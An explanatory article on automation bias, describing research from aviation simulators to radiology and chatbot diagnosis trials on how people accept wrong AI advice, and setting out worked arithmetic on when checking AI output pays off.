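# Automation bias: how reliance on AI advice affects human judgement and jobs

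## What automation bias is and why it is seen as a risk

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and to discount, or not look for, evidence against it. Psychologists first studied it in aircraft cockpits. In one set of simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in the 1990s, researchers made the crew alerting display show a false engine fire warning. During preparation, the pilots had been reminded that they had five other indicators of an engine fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

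These pilots made a commission error, which means acting on wrong advice from the system. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, give the example of a pilot on autopilot who fails to correct a drift in altitude because no alert sounds, although the altimeter reading does not match the flight plan. They argue that either error counts as automation bias only if the person had access to evidence that the system was wrong. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction therefore shows the bias if the flight instruments contradict it, but not if nothing does. They also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload, because a person with no time to check has not really chosen to trust the system. Automation bias overlaps with automation complacency, which is checking a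 system too little because it usually works, and with over-reliance, which is following AI advice when it is wrong.

AI assistance takes several forms, each of which gives the person a different task. When a system recommends a decision, such as a diagnosis or the refusal of a benefit claim, the person is supposed to examine the case, form a view and then accept the recommendation or change it. When a system issues an alert, the person should check whether the event is real while still watching for events that set off no alert. Software that ranks job applicants leaves the recruiter to decide how far down the list to read, and the typical omission error is failing to open a good candidate's application near the bottom. When AI drafts an answer, such as a letter or a summary of several reports, the person becomes an editor, who can make both kinds of error in the same text by leaving in a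 false statement and failing to notice that a fact is missing. Jovchevski and colleagues, drawing on a 2010 account by Parasuraman and Manzey, note that automation bias tends to be stronger when a system recommends a specific action than when it only supports the person's own analysis.

### From control rooms to cockpits

Concern about this problem predates the term "automation bias". In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) examined industrial plants where computers had taken over the routine running of a process. Bainbridge observed that designers often regard human operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system, yet leave them the tasks that the designers cannot automate. In practice, operators must watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and automation makes both tasks harder.

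Monitoring an automated system is hard because people cannot stay attentive for long when little happens. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies going back to 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch on a display with very little activity for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also lose skills they don't use, which makes it hard for them to take over. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner, and a takeover usually comes when something has already gone wrong and more skill than average is needed. Bainbridge added that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

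Bainbridge also described a deeper problem, which applies almost unchanged to AI. Engineers install the computer because it decides better than the operator, then ask the operator to check its decisions. The computer works faster and weighs more variables, so the operator cannot follow its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear what the operator should judge by. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". An operator who simply carries out the computer's instructions acts as a transducer, a device that turns one kind of signal into another, and the computer could equally well drive a more reliable one. Still, the paper predicted that people would always have a substantial part in automated systems, because some automation costs more than it is worth and the public will not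 accept certain high-risk systems with no human in them. Most of this was reasoning from engineering practice and a handful of earlier studies, with no new experiment.

The experiments came from aviation. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 study by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and others, in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots in a simulated engine fire to shut down the engine that was not burning. Among pilots with the automated checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues wrote in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996) that flight computers could by then fly the aircraft, diagnose malfunctions, and recommend or carry out decisions. *Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, defined the term as the errors of omission and commission that people make when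 they use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. Later writers mostly use the term for the tendency that leads to these errors.

None of this settled whether the automation had caused people to miss events. People also overlook things without a computer, so an omission error might reflect ordinary inattention. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment designed to separate the two explanations. Skitka's *Automation*, the final report to NASA on the research programme, describes the design in detail. Eighty students flew a simplified simulator for eight trials of a little over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever the symbol passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons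 when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do, while the rest had only the map and the gauges.

The researchers told the aided group that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that the other instruments were always right. The aid gave no instruction on six of the 100 events and a wrong instruction on six others.

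| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

In the top row, both groups faced the same six events with the same instruments and no prompt, but the group that was used to prompts missed about thirteen times as many. This is good evidence that the aid itself lowered vigilance. The 65% rate for commission errors is weaker evidence because it has no control group, since people without an aid cannot follow its wrong instructions. Still, only one participant in the aided group resisted all six wrong instructions, and 23% followed every one.

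Skitka, Mosier and Burdick wrote that people without the aid out-performed those who had a very but not perfectly reliable one. This was true for the events the aid got wrong, but over the whole session the aided group did better, by about five events in a hundred, because the aid was right far more often than it was wrong. So an aid can cause automation bias and still be worth having, and an error rate measured only on the aid's mistakes is weak evidence of whether people should use it.

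Everyone in the aided group remembered that the gauges were accurate, and only three of the 40 described the aid as fully reliable. They followed it even though, on average, they underestimated it, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

These were students with ten minutes' practice on a task much simpler than flying, so the exact percentages can't be assumed to hold for professionals. But the engine-fire trials suggest that training does not eliminate the problem. In a follow-up simulator study, Skitka compared 48 people working alone with 48 two-person crews in which both members were responsible for monitoring. The crews made about as many errors as the individuals.

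### From cockpits to AI

The researchers expected the problem to appear in other fields. Their 1996 paper named air traffic control as the next place for decision aids, and their 1999 paper opened with intensive care units and nuclear power plants alongside cockpits. Concern later extended to medicine and then to AI. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, found that earlier reviews had dealt with conventional computer aids, so they reviewed the evidence on AI. Their review covers 35 experimental studies from January 2015 to April 2025, with 19,774 participants in all. Twenty of the studies appeared in 2023 and 2024. They consider the subject urgent because AI now advises people in health care, law and public administration, where a wrong decision can do serious harm.

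In the simulator, participants could check the machine against a gauge they knew to be accurate. A doctor who disagrees with an AI about a scan has only their own reading of the same image, which may be worse than the AI's. This makes it harder to tell when a person who defers to an AI has made a mistake.

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists automation bias among the "risks to human autonomy". The report is a synthesis of research, with contributions from over 100 experts and advice from nominees of more than 30 countries. It defines autonomy as a capacity for self-rule, which requires values and motives that are one's own and the freedom and ability to act on them. Both requirements depend on competence, meaning the ability to understand, plan and regulate oneself. According to the report, automation bias damages competence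 by discouraging people from reasoning actively and checking what they receive, which in turn makes their judgement less authentically their own and weakens their ability to act independently.

As evidence of automation bias, Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Bengio and colleagues note that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. They also report an argument that weaker decision-making skills could leave people unable to oversee AI in critical sectors, but call such society-wide effects highly speculative.

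Jovchevski and colleagues raise a similar worry from moral philosophy. They are mainly concerned with operators who follow a machine's advice despite having seen evidence against it. They argue that such operators give up some control over their own agency and, in high-stakes work, also fail in a duty to exercise human judgement. On this view, a hospital or court that puts a person in charge of a decision wants that person's judgement, and does not get it if the person only passes on the machine's advice.

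### The argument in five premises

Two larger fears grow out of these findings. One is that people who work with AI will stop thinking for themselves and lose their skills. The other is that human decision-makers will lose their jobs. Bengio and colleagues treat the labour market in a separate section from autonomy, but the two fears share a starting point, and the reasoning behind them can be written as a single argument:

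1. **People accept wrong machine advice.** Faced with a wrong recommendation, or with silence where there should have been a warning, many people go along with the machine even when evidence against it is within reach.
2. **Habitual acceptance replaces their own thinking.** After a long run of acceptable answers, people no longer form a view of the case and compare it with the machine's. They start from the machine's answer and end there.
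3. **Judgement that people do not exercise fades or never forms.** The experienced worker loses a skill through disuse. The newcomer, who has had the tool from the first day, does not acquire it.
4. **A reviewer who always agrees adds nothing.** A human reviewer is a person who sees an AI's output before it takes effect and can change it. If the reviewer never changes anything, the decisions are exactly those the AI would have made alone.
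5. **Employers then drop the reviewer.** Review costs wages and time. An employer who sees that the decisions come out the same without it stops paying for it, and the human work disappears.

The fear about thinking and skill depends only on the first three premises, while the fear about jobs depends on the first and the last two. The third premise also strengthens the second fear, because a reviewer whose own judgement has faded finds fewer reasons to disagree with the machine's advice.

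## Why people defer to machines, and when deferring is a mistake

People follow wrong machine advice for several reasons, some of them good. A clerk with forty cases to get through and an assistant that is nearly always right would be foolish to redo all forty. An account of automation bias therefore has to explain why people defer and how to tell when deferring is a mistake.

### What makes people defer

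People sometimes defer to machines because their attention is divided. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on automation complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated as separate subjects. They found that both experts and beginners become complacent when they have several tasks at once and the tasks they do by hand compete with the automated one for their attention. An operator who has to steer, answer the radio and watch an automated fuel system will look at the fuel gauge less and less, because the system has rarely needed help.

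Complacency is only a failure to monitor, whereas automation bias also covers how people use the information they have. A pilot who reads a gauge that contradicts the computer and follows the computer anyway shows automation bias but not complacency. The two overlap when someone makes an omission error because they have stopped looking.

Accepting an answer also takes less effort than working one out. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of effort in the experiment with 2,784 online workers in the United States that the International AI Safety Report cites. Each worker looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that the screen attributed to an AI, and the worker had to mark it as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written these figures themselves, which let them control where the errors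 fell. Some workers only had to mark an error, while others also had to find the right figure and type it in.

Workers who had to supply the right figure marked fewer suggestions as wrong. As the researchers had predicted, they missed more of the AI's errors, but they also changed fewer correct suggestions. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other group, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for the workers' characteristics. So the extra work made people more reluctant to disagree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the score were wrong, a far higher share than in most tools people choose to use. With a more accurate AI, the same reluctance would probably have raised accuracy. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference, perhaps because the task was hard and most workers were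 already trying.

Seeing the AI's answer first can also pull a person's own estimate towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which anchoring on AI advice was stronger when people had little time. They also tested whether early experience fixes people's opinion of the system, by making the first three suggestions all correct for some workers and all wrong for others. This made no difference to how the workers handled the remaining seven tables. But in an earlier experiment they cite, people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors, so the question is still open. The 2025 experiment also can't show how far the suggestions shifted people's answers, because every worker saw suggestions.

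Workers' attitudes to AI made more difference than anything the researchers varied. About 1,230 of the workers had filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI and automation before the task. Those who thought well of AI let more errors through. The sceptics changed more correct suggestions, but they caught enough errors to be more accurate overall. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a similar link. People who said they relied on the AI more did follow its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.43. That accounts for about 18% of the variation between people, so what someone says about trusting an AI only roughly predicts what they will do. High regard for the machine cannot fully explain why people defer to it, since the students in Skitka's simulator underrated their computer aid and followed it anyway.

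### When checking pays

Checking takes time and attention, so people have to choose what to check. A check is worth making when

*chance that the AI is wrong × chance that the check catches the error × loss avoided > cost of the check.*

Suppose an undetected error does $100 of damage, and a check costs $4 and catches half of all errors. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a check saves an average of 0.10 × 0.5 × $100 = $5, so it is worth doing. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the same check saves only $2.50, and the user is better off skipping it. The check breaks even when the AI is wrong 8% of the time.

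The AI's average error rate is only a starting point for estimating the chance that it is wrong in a particular case. If an instrument reading contradicts the AI, that chance might be 50% even though the average is 5%, and a check would then be worth 25. A good overall record therefore does not excuse ignoring contrary evidence.

The chance of catching an error depends on the error and on the person. Workers in the emissions experiment caught 82% of errors when the AI's figure had a wrong digit, about 77% when the figure came from the wrong year or category, and only 31% when spotting the error required an understanding of the reporting rules. At a catch rate of 31%, checking an AI that is right 90% of the time saves 3.1, which is less than the check costs. The simple rule also leaves out the damage a check can do by leading people to reject correct advice. One table contained a correct suggestion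 that only someone with specialist knowledge could confirm, and about four in five workers rejected it.

Users may fail to check an AI's advice for different reasons, even when checking is worthwhile. The table below starts with the AI that is right 90% of the time and changes one number at a time.

| Situation | Chance the AI is wrong | Chance the check catches it | Loss avoided | Value of a check that costs 4 |
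|---|---|---|---|---|
| True figures | 10% | 50% | 100 | 5 |
| User overrates the AI | 5%, in the user's opinion | 50% | 100 | 2.5 |
| User bears a fifth of the loss | 10% | 50% | 20 | 1 |
| User's attention lapses | 10% | 10% | 100 | 1 |

Accurate information about the AI's errors could correct a user who overrates it. It will not change the mind of a user who bears only a fifth of the loss, because checking costs that user 4 and saves them 1. They may already understand the AI perfectly well. A user whose attention lapses may sincerely intend to check, and may even spend the time, but hardly looks. All three users let wrong answers through, so an experiment that only counts accepted errors cannot distinguish between the three explanations.

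Volunteers in experiments lose little or nothing when they accept a wrong answer about an invented case. This matters when interpreting the results, because people seem to respond to what is at stake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes research in which people were less likely to over-rely on AI when a right answer mattered to them. For example, someone is more careful when using AI to write an email to their boss than when using it to judge whether a stranger's tweet sounds positive.

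### Over-delegation without any bias

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, use a mathematical model to study what happens when a worker and their employer have different stakes. The worker chooses between doing a task by hand and giving it to an AI. If they use the AI, they decide how much effort to put into verifying its output, and redo the task if they find an error. The worker is unbiased, knows how good the AI is, and chooses whatever suits them best.

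The rule for when checking is worthwhile has the same form as the rule above, but it also accounts for the worker's own mistakes and the effort of redoing the task. Both make catching an error less valuable. Suppose the worker in the earlier example redoes tasks correctly 80% of the time, at a cost of 10 per task. Catching an error is then worth 70 instead of 100, and checking an AI that is right 90% of the time saves 3.5 on average. Checking costs 4, so it is no longer worthwhile.

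Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with a worker who succeeds 75% of the time and an AI that succeeds 65% of the time. Success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the employer, while failure means they lose 6 and 12. The worker is poor at spotting AI errors, and doing the task by hand takes 2.5 in effort, 30% of which is also deducted from the employer's return. The worker's average return is 2 from doing the task by hand and 3.1 from passing on the AI's answer unchecked. The worker therefore passes it on, and the employer's average return falls from 6.75 to 4.9. Huang and colleagues call this rational over-delegation.

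A more accurate AI can leave the employer worse off. A faster worker, who spends only 1 in effort, gets 3.5 from working by hand and so ignores an AI that is right 65% of the time. If the AI improves to 70%, its unchecked answers are worth 3.8 to the worker, who now hands over every task. The AI is still less accurate than the worker, so the employer's return drops from 7.2 to 6.2. The drop is abrupt because the worker's best choice switches from delegating nothing to delegating everything. Workers who are good at spotting errors produce better results with the improved AI, because they can delegate tasks and check the answers. If workers overestimate the AI, more of them delegate too much.

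To show how the model could use real data, Huang and colleagues applied it to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on every finding in 17 cases. With the AI's output, the clinician did so in 15 and spent about a third less time per case. Over-delegation would produce this pattern, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues do not offer it as a test of the theory. The model also assumes that checking never turns a right answer into a wrong one, which the emissions experiment contradicts. Still, the model shows that employers can receive unchecked AI output from staff who have no false beliefs and pay full attention.

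### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

The opposite of over-reliance is under-reliance, which means rejecting AI advice when it is right. The rate at which people agree with an AI measures neither, because a person who agrees may have reached the same answer alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed that people should answer first, then see the advice and have a chance to change their answer. They look only at cases where the person and the AI initially disagree and one of them is right, and calculate two ratios:

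- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person takes the AI's advice, out of those where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the person keeps their own answer, out of those where the person was initially right and the AI was wrong.

Suppose a person and an AI each decide whether the same 100 insurance claims are genuine. The person gets 70 right and the AI gets 80.

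| Person's first answer | AI's advice | Cases | What the person does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Keeps the answer | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches in 10 | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Keeps the answer in 8 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps the answer | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 10 out of 20, or 50%, and relative self-reliance is 8 out of 10, or 80%. The person finishes with 78 right answers, which is better than working alone but slightly worse than the AI. A more compliant person, who switched in 16 of the 20 cases and held firm in only 6 of the 10, would finish with 82. Resisting wrong advice more often therefore doesn't help if the person also resists too much right advice. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate when the person and the AI together beat the better of the two alone, so only the second person's reliance is appropriate.

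Researchers have not agreed on how to count over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used these ratios, while another ten used an older method based only on the final answer. Under the older method, agreeing with wrong advice always counts as over-reliance, even if the person had made the same error before seeing the advice. The person in the example would have over-relied in 12 of the 20 cases where the AI was wrong, or 60%. By Schemmer's method, the figure for the same behaviour is 2 out of 10, or 20%.

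Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, using 16 reviews chosen so that the AI was right on exactly half. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict switched to it in 30% of cases where they had been wrong and the AI was right, and in 28% of cases where they had been right and the AI was wrong. These rates are nearly equal, as they would be if participants could not tell good advice from bad. The results therefore do not support Schemmer and colleagues' interpretation that people could recognise wrong advice, which they based on participants resisting it 72% of the time. A second group, who also saw which words had led to the AI's verdict, switched in 39% of cases when the advice was right and 31% when it was wrong, so they may have told the two apart a little.

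In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice in only about 40% of trials. That is much lower than 72%, but the tasks differed and the two percentages may not cover the same cases. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed made participants commit to an answer before they saw the advice. Many real systems show the advice straight away, when users have no answer of their own to defend, so these experiments may understate over-reliance in ordinary use. Twenty of the 22 also tested lay people, who may react differently from professionals.

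### Three hard cases

A user who would be right in 80% of cases alone gets far better results by always following an AI that is right in 95%. Yet this user's relative self-reliance is zero, the worst possible score. Schemmer and colleagues cite an earlier view that a person who is right half the time should always rely on a machine that is right 99% of the time. Raees and Papangelis disagree. They argue that a user who accepts everything from a highly accurate system is merely complying with it, which is not appropriate reliance.

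Whether deferring is a mistake depends on whether the user can spot the AI's errors. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which have no detectable pattern, from systematic ones, which people can learn to recognise. If the errors are random, a user who overrides the AI will mostly overturn right answers. For example, ten overrides that fix three errors and spoil seven right answers would cut the score from 95 to 91. On yes-or-no questions, overriding helps only if more than half of the overrides are right. A user who cannot manage that should follow the AI every time, because that is the best available policy even though it means over-relying in some cases. But if the user knows that the AI often fails on handwritten forms, for example, it is a mistake to accept its answers on those forms without checking them, even if its average accuracy is high. Schemmer and colleagues add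 that the ethical standard may differ from the performance standard where people have a duty of oversight.

Relying on a calculator for a long multiplication is sensible, because repeating it by hand would waste time and the person would be more likely than the machine to get it wrong. But typing errors are common, and a rough estimate takes only a few seconds. Someone who wants 19 times 21 but types an extra zero will get 3,990. Accepting that answer is automation bias, because they could easily have checked it against 20 times 20, which is 400.

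Patients usually cannot check a specialist's diagnosis, so they rely on the specialist's training and licence, on colleagues who would notice a bad record, and on the option of a second opinion when the decision is serious. Deferring on these grounds is reasonable, though patients should still mention a drug allergy that is missing from their file. A person can defer to an AI on similar grounds if someone competent has measured its errors on cases like theirs. Trust in the specialist is misplaced if the specialist only passes on an AI's answer.

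### Aversion and appreciation

Some people defer too little, discounting a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. This tendency is called algorithm aversion. In the experiments that made the term widely known, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let some participants watch a statistical model make forecasts, then asked them to choose between the model and a human forecaster for later forecasts that affected their pay. Participants who had watched the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human. Beck and colleagues conclude from this and later work that people give disproportionate weight to an algorithm's failures when they judge it.

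In several experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person, a preference they called algorithm appreciation. The tasks included estimating a stranger's weight from a photograph and forecasting how popular songs would be. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly took less of the algorithm's advice than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

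These results can be reconciled, because people showed aversion after watching a machine fail and appreciation when they had no record of its failures. People may start out fairly confident in a machine and then lose too much confidence after seeing it make a mistake. If so, the same person could rely on a tool too much in the first month and too little in the second. The emissions experiment does not quite fit this explanation, since three wrong suggestions at the start hardly changed what the workers did next, but many workers may not have noticed the errors. Beck and colleagues report that the difficulty of the task and people's knowledge of AI also influence which tendency is stronger.

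### Why the right amount of trust depends on the model

How much a user should trust a chatbot depends partly on what it does when it does not know the answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions that models may decline to answer. A model that does not answer a question correctly has either guessed wrong or declined, and the "hallucination rate" is the share of these cases in which it guessed. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus came first overall mainly because of its low hallucination rate, while models from OpenAI and xAI ranked high mainly because they answered more questions correctly.

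Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. The cautious model guesses on 5% of the remaining 40, and the other guesses on 60%. If all the guesses are wrong, about 3% of the cautious model's answers will be wrong, compared with 29% of the other's. With the costs used earlier, checking an answer costs 4 and saves about 1.6 for the cautious model and about 14 for the other. A user who checks both equally is therefore either wasting effort on the cautious model or accepting too many errors from the other.

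The test uses hard questions, so error rates in everyday use should be lower. A model can also get a low guessing rate by declining nearly every question, so a low rate doesn't make it useful. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest guessing rate, 1%, for a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, while the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% of the questions correctly.

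The right level of trust also changes quickly. In its first results, from November 2025, Artificial Analysis found that even the best models gave right answers only slightly more often than wrong ones. By October 2026 the firm had to remove questions that had become too easy. A user who decided in 2025 how carefully to check a chatbot's answers has probably changed models since, but may still be checking just as carefully as before.

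## Studies of doctors using AI advice

Medicine has produced the most careful tests of the argument's first premise, that people accept wrong machine advice. Researchers can collect scans or case histories with a known diagnosis, attach right or wrong advice to them, and count how often doctors follow it. To measure the harm, they also need to test doctors on the same cases without AI, because the cases an AI gets wrong may be hard for people too. Some of the best-known studies lack that comparison.

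### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and grade each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

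| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high, an error that can send a healthy woman for further tests.

These differences are large, but they do not show how much harm the wrong suggestions did. The researchers acknowledged that they had not compared the results with reading without AI, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging. The 12 images with wrong suggestions might have been harder than the rest. A radiologist could also be wrong without having copied the suggestion, because the scale has several grades. Over all 40 images, the inexperienced group's average works out at about 62% correct,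 below the 70% they would have scored by accepting every suggestion, because they lost more by departing from right suggestions than they gained by resisting wrong ones.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme in Britain interpret 60 cases without AI, then the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. The images were the same both times, so their difficulty cannot explain the drop. The misses were omission errors, and eye-tracking gave a small hint of how they arose. In these cases, the readers' eyes settled on slightly fewer points per second with the AI (0.44) than without it (0.47).

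The AI had also wrongly marked 14 healthy cases as suspicious. Readers did better on these cases with AI, correctly clearing 39% instead of 21%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the study, describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without AI and only two did with it. The AI had marked three areas on that image, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. The low scores may have reassured the readers, even though the marks were mistakes. If so, these readers were more easily misled when the AI missed something than when it raised a false alarm. Radiologists also seem able to resist bad advice much of the time. In a study from Milan described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, they followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases.

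### Errors that doctors would have made anyway

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, asked 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students to diagnose 21 photographs of eardrums as normal, acutely infected, or having fluid behind the eardrum without an acute infection. The participants first judged all the photographs alone, then judged them again straight afterwards with suggestions presented as an AI's. One of the researchers had made up the suggestions, and three of the 21 were wrong.

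| Average accuracy | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 18 photographs with right advice | 67% | 83% |
| 3 photographs with wrong advice | 41% | 25% |
| All 21 photographs | 64% | 75% |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points, little more than a quarter of the 58-point gap in the last column between the three photographs with wrong advice and the 18 with right advice. Participants had already done 26 points worse on those three photographs without any advice, and right advice raised accuracy on the other 18 by 16 points. Dratsch's design provides only the comparison in the last column, so it can't separate these effects.

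Wrong advice still had a substantial effect. Participants gave up the right answer in 174 of the 322 cases (54%) where they had been right alone and then saw wrong advice. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, since people are not perfectly consistent. About 10% of wrong answers became right on the second viewing even though the advice was wrong.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found another way to separate the AI's influence from ordinary error. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients with hard-to-diagnose conditions. An AI assistant produced diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only 140, chosen at random. When the assistant's leading diagnosis was wrong, doctors made the same mistake 56% of the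 time if they could see it, after statistical adjustment, and 39% of the time if they could not. The difference of 17 percentage points, rather than the full 56%, estimates the effect of seeing the AI's wrong diagnosis.

The 17-point difference could be due to chance, as its 95% confidence interval runs from −3 to 37 points. There is stronger evidence that the assistant helps. Doctors using it included the correct diagnosis among their top three 75% of the time, compared with 62% without it. However, the company that makes the assistant is listed among the authors' affiliations, and the doctors without it had no reference material, which probably makes the assistant look more helpful than it is.

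### Advice from chatbots

Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors from automation bias in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the doctors and left the recommendations unaltered for the rest. Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group they came from, giving credit for the reasoning and the proposed next steps as well as the diagnosis.

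The doctors who received some wrong advice scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), according to the preprint. Their first-choice diagnosis was also right less often, by 18.3 points. These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors affected only those three cases, the drop in them was about 28 points. Consulting the chatbot was optional, and about 70% of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The effect on doctors who read the wrong advice may therefore have been even larger.

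The trial shows that 20 hours of training does not make doctors immune to automation bias. It cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. Both groups also had a chatbot, so the trial doesn't show whether the 73.3% is above or below what doctors would have scored with only their usual reference works.

*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a Stanford trial that tested whether doctors would change their minds after using AI. Fifty American doctors watched a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain and answered four questions about the case. After each answer, they saw advice from GPT-4 or could put questions to it, and could then revise their answer. Half the doctors saw a white man and half saw a Black woman reading the same script. Average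 scores rose from 47% to 65% among doctors who saw the man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the woman. Much of the gain came from the first question, on where to send the patient, which only 12% had initially answered correctly.

The trial randomised which patient the doctors saw. Every doctor received AI advice, so there was no comparison group that reconsidered the question without it. The chatbot also worked from a text summary that stated the abnormality on the heart trace, while the doctors had to spot it on an image, although the researchers doubt that this explains the gain. The results show that doctors are willing to act on good advice, but the trial did not test whether they would reject bad advice. When Goh and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same case in May 2024, after the study, it sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days instead of sending the patient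 to the emergency department. Doctors who had learned to trust its earlier answers would have had no warning of the change.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from a chatbot that is usually right. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for doctors without it. But the model alone scored 92%.

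### How often wrong advice changes the outcome

Pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample. Because these estimates can be slightly or badly wrong, researchers can measure how far advice moves them. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 trained pathology experts make this estimate for 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate shown. The experts were under time pressure for half of the images.

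The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but in about 7% of cases wrong advice led them to change a correct initial judgement. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger, because hurried experts moved further towards the AI's estimate.

A measure called the weight of advice shows how far a person moves:

*weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate).*

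An expert who first says 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of advice of 0.5. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate. They call this anchoring, but they also cite research suggesting that it is generally rational to give independent advice about half the weight, because averaging two estimates cancels some of the error in each. A weight near one half is therefore weak evidence of bias. The effect of time pressure is better evidence, because having less time does not make the AI more accurate.

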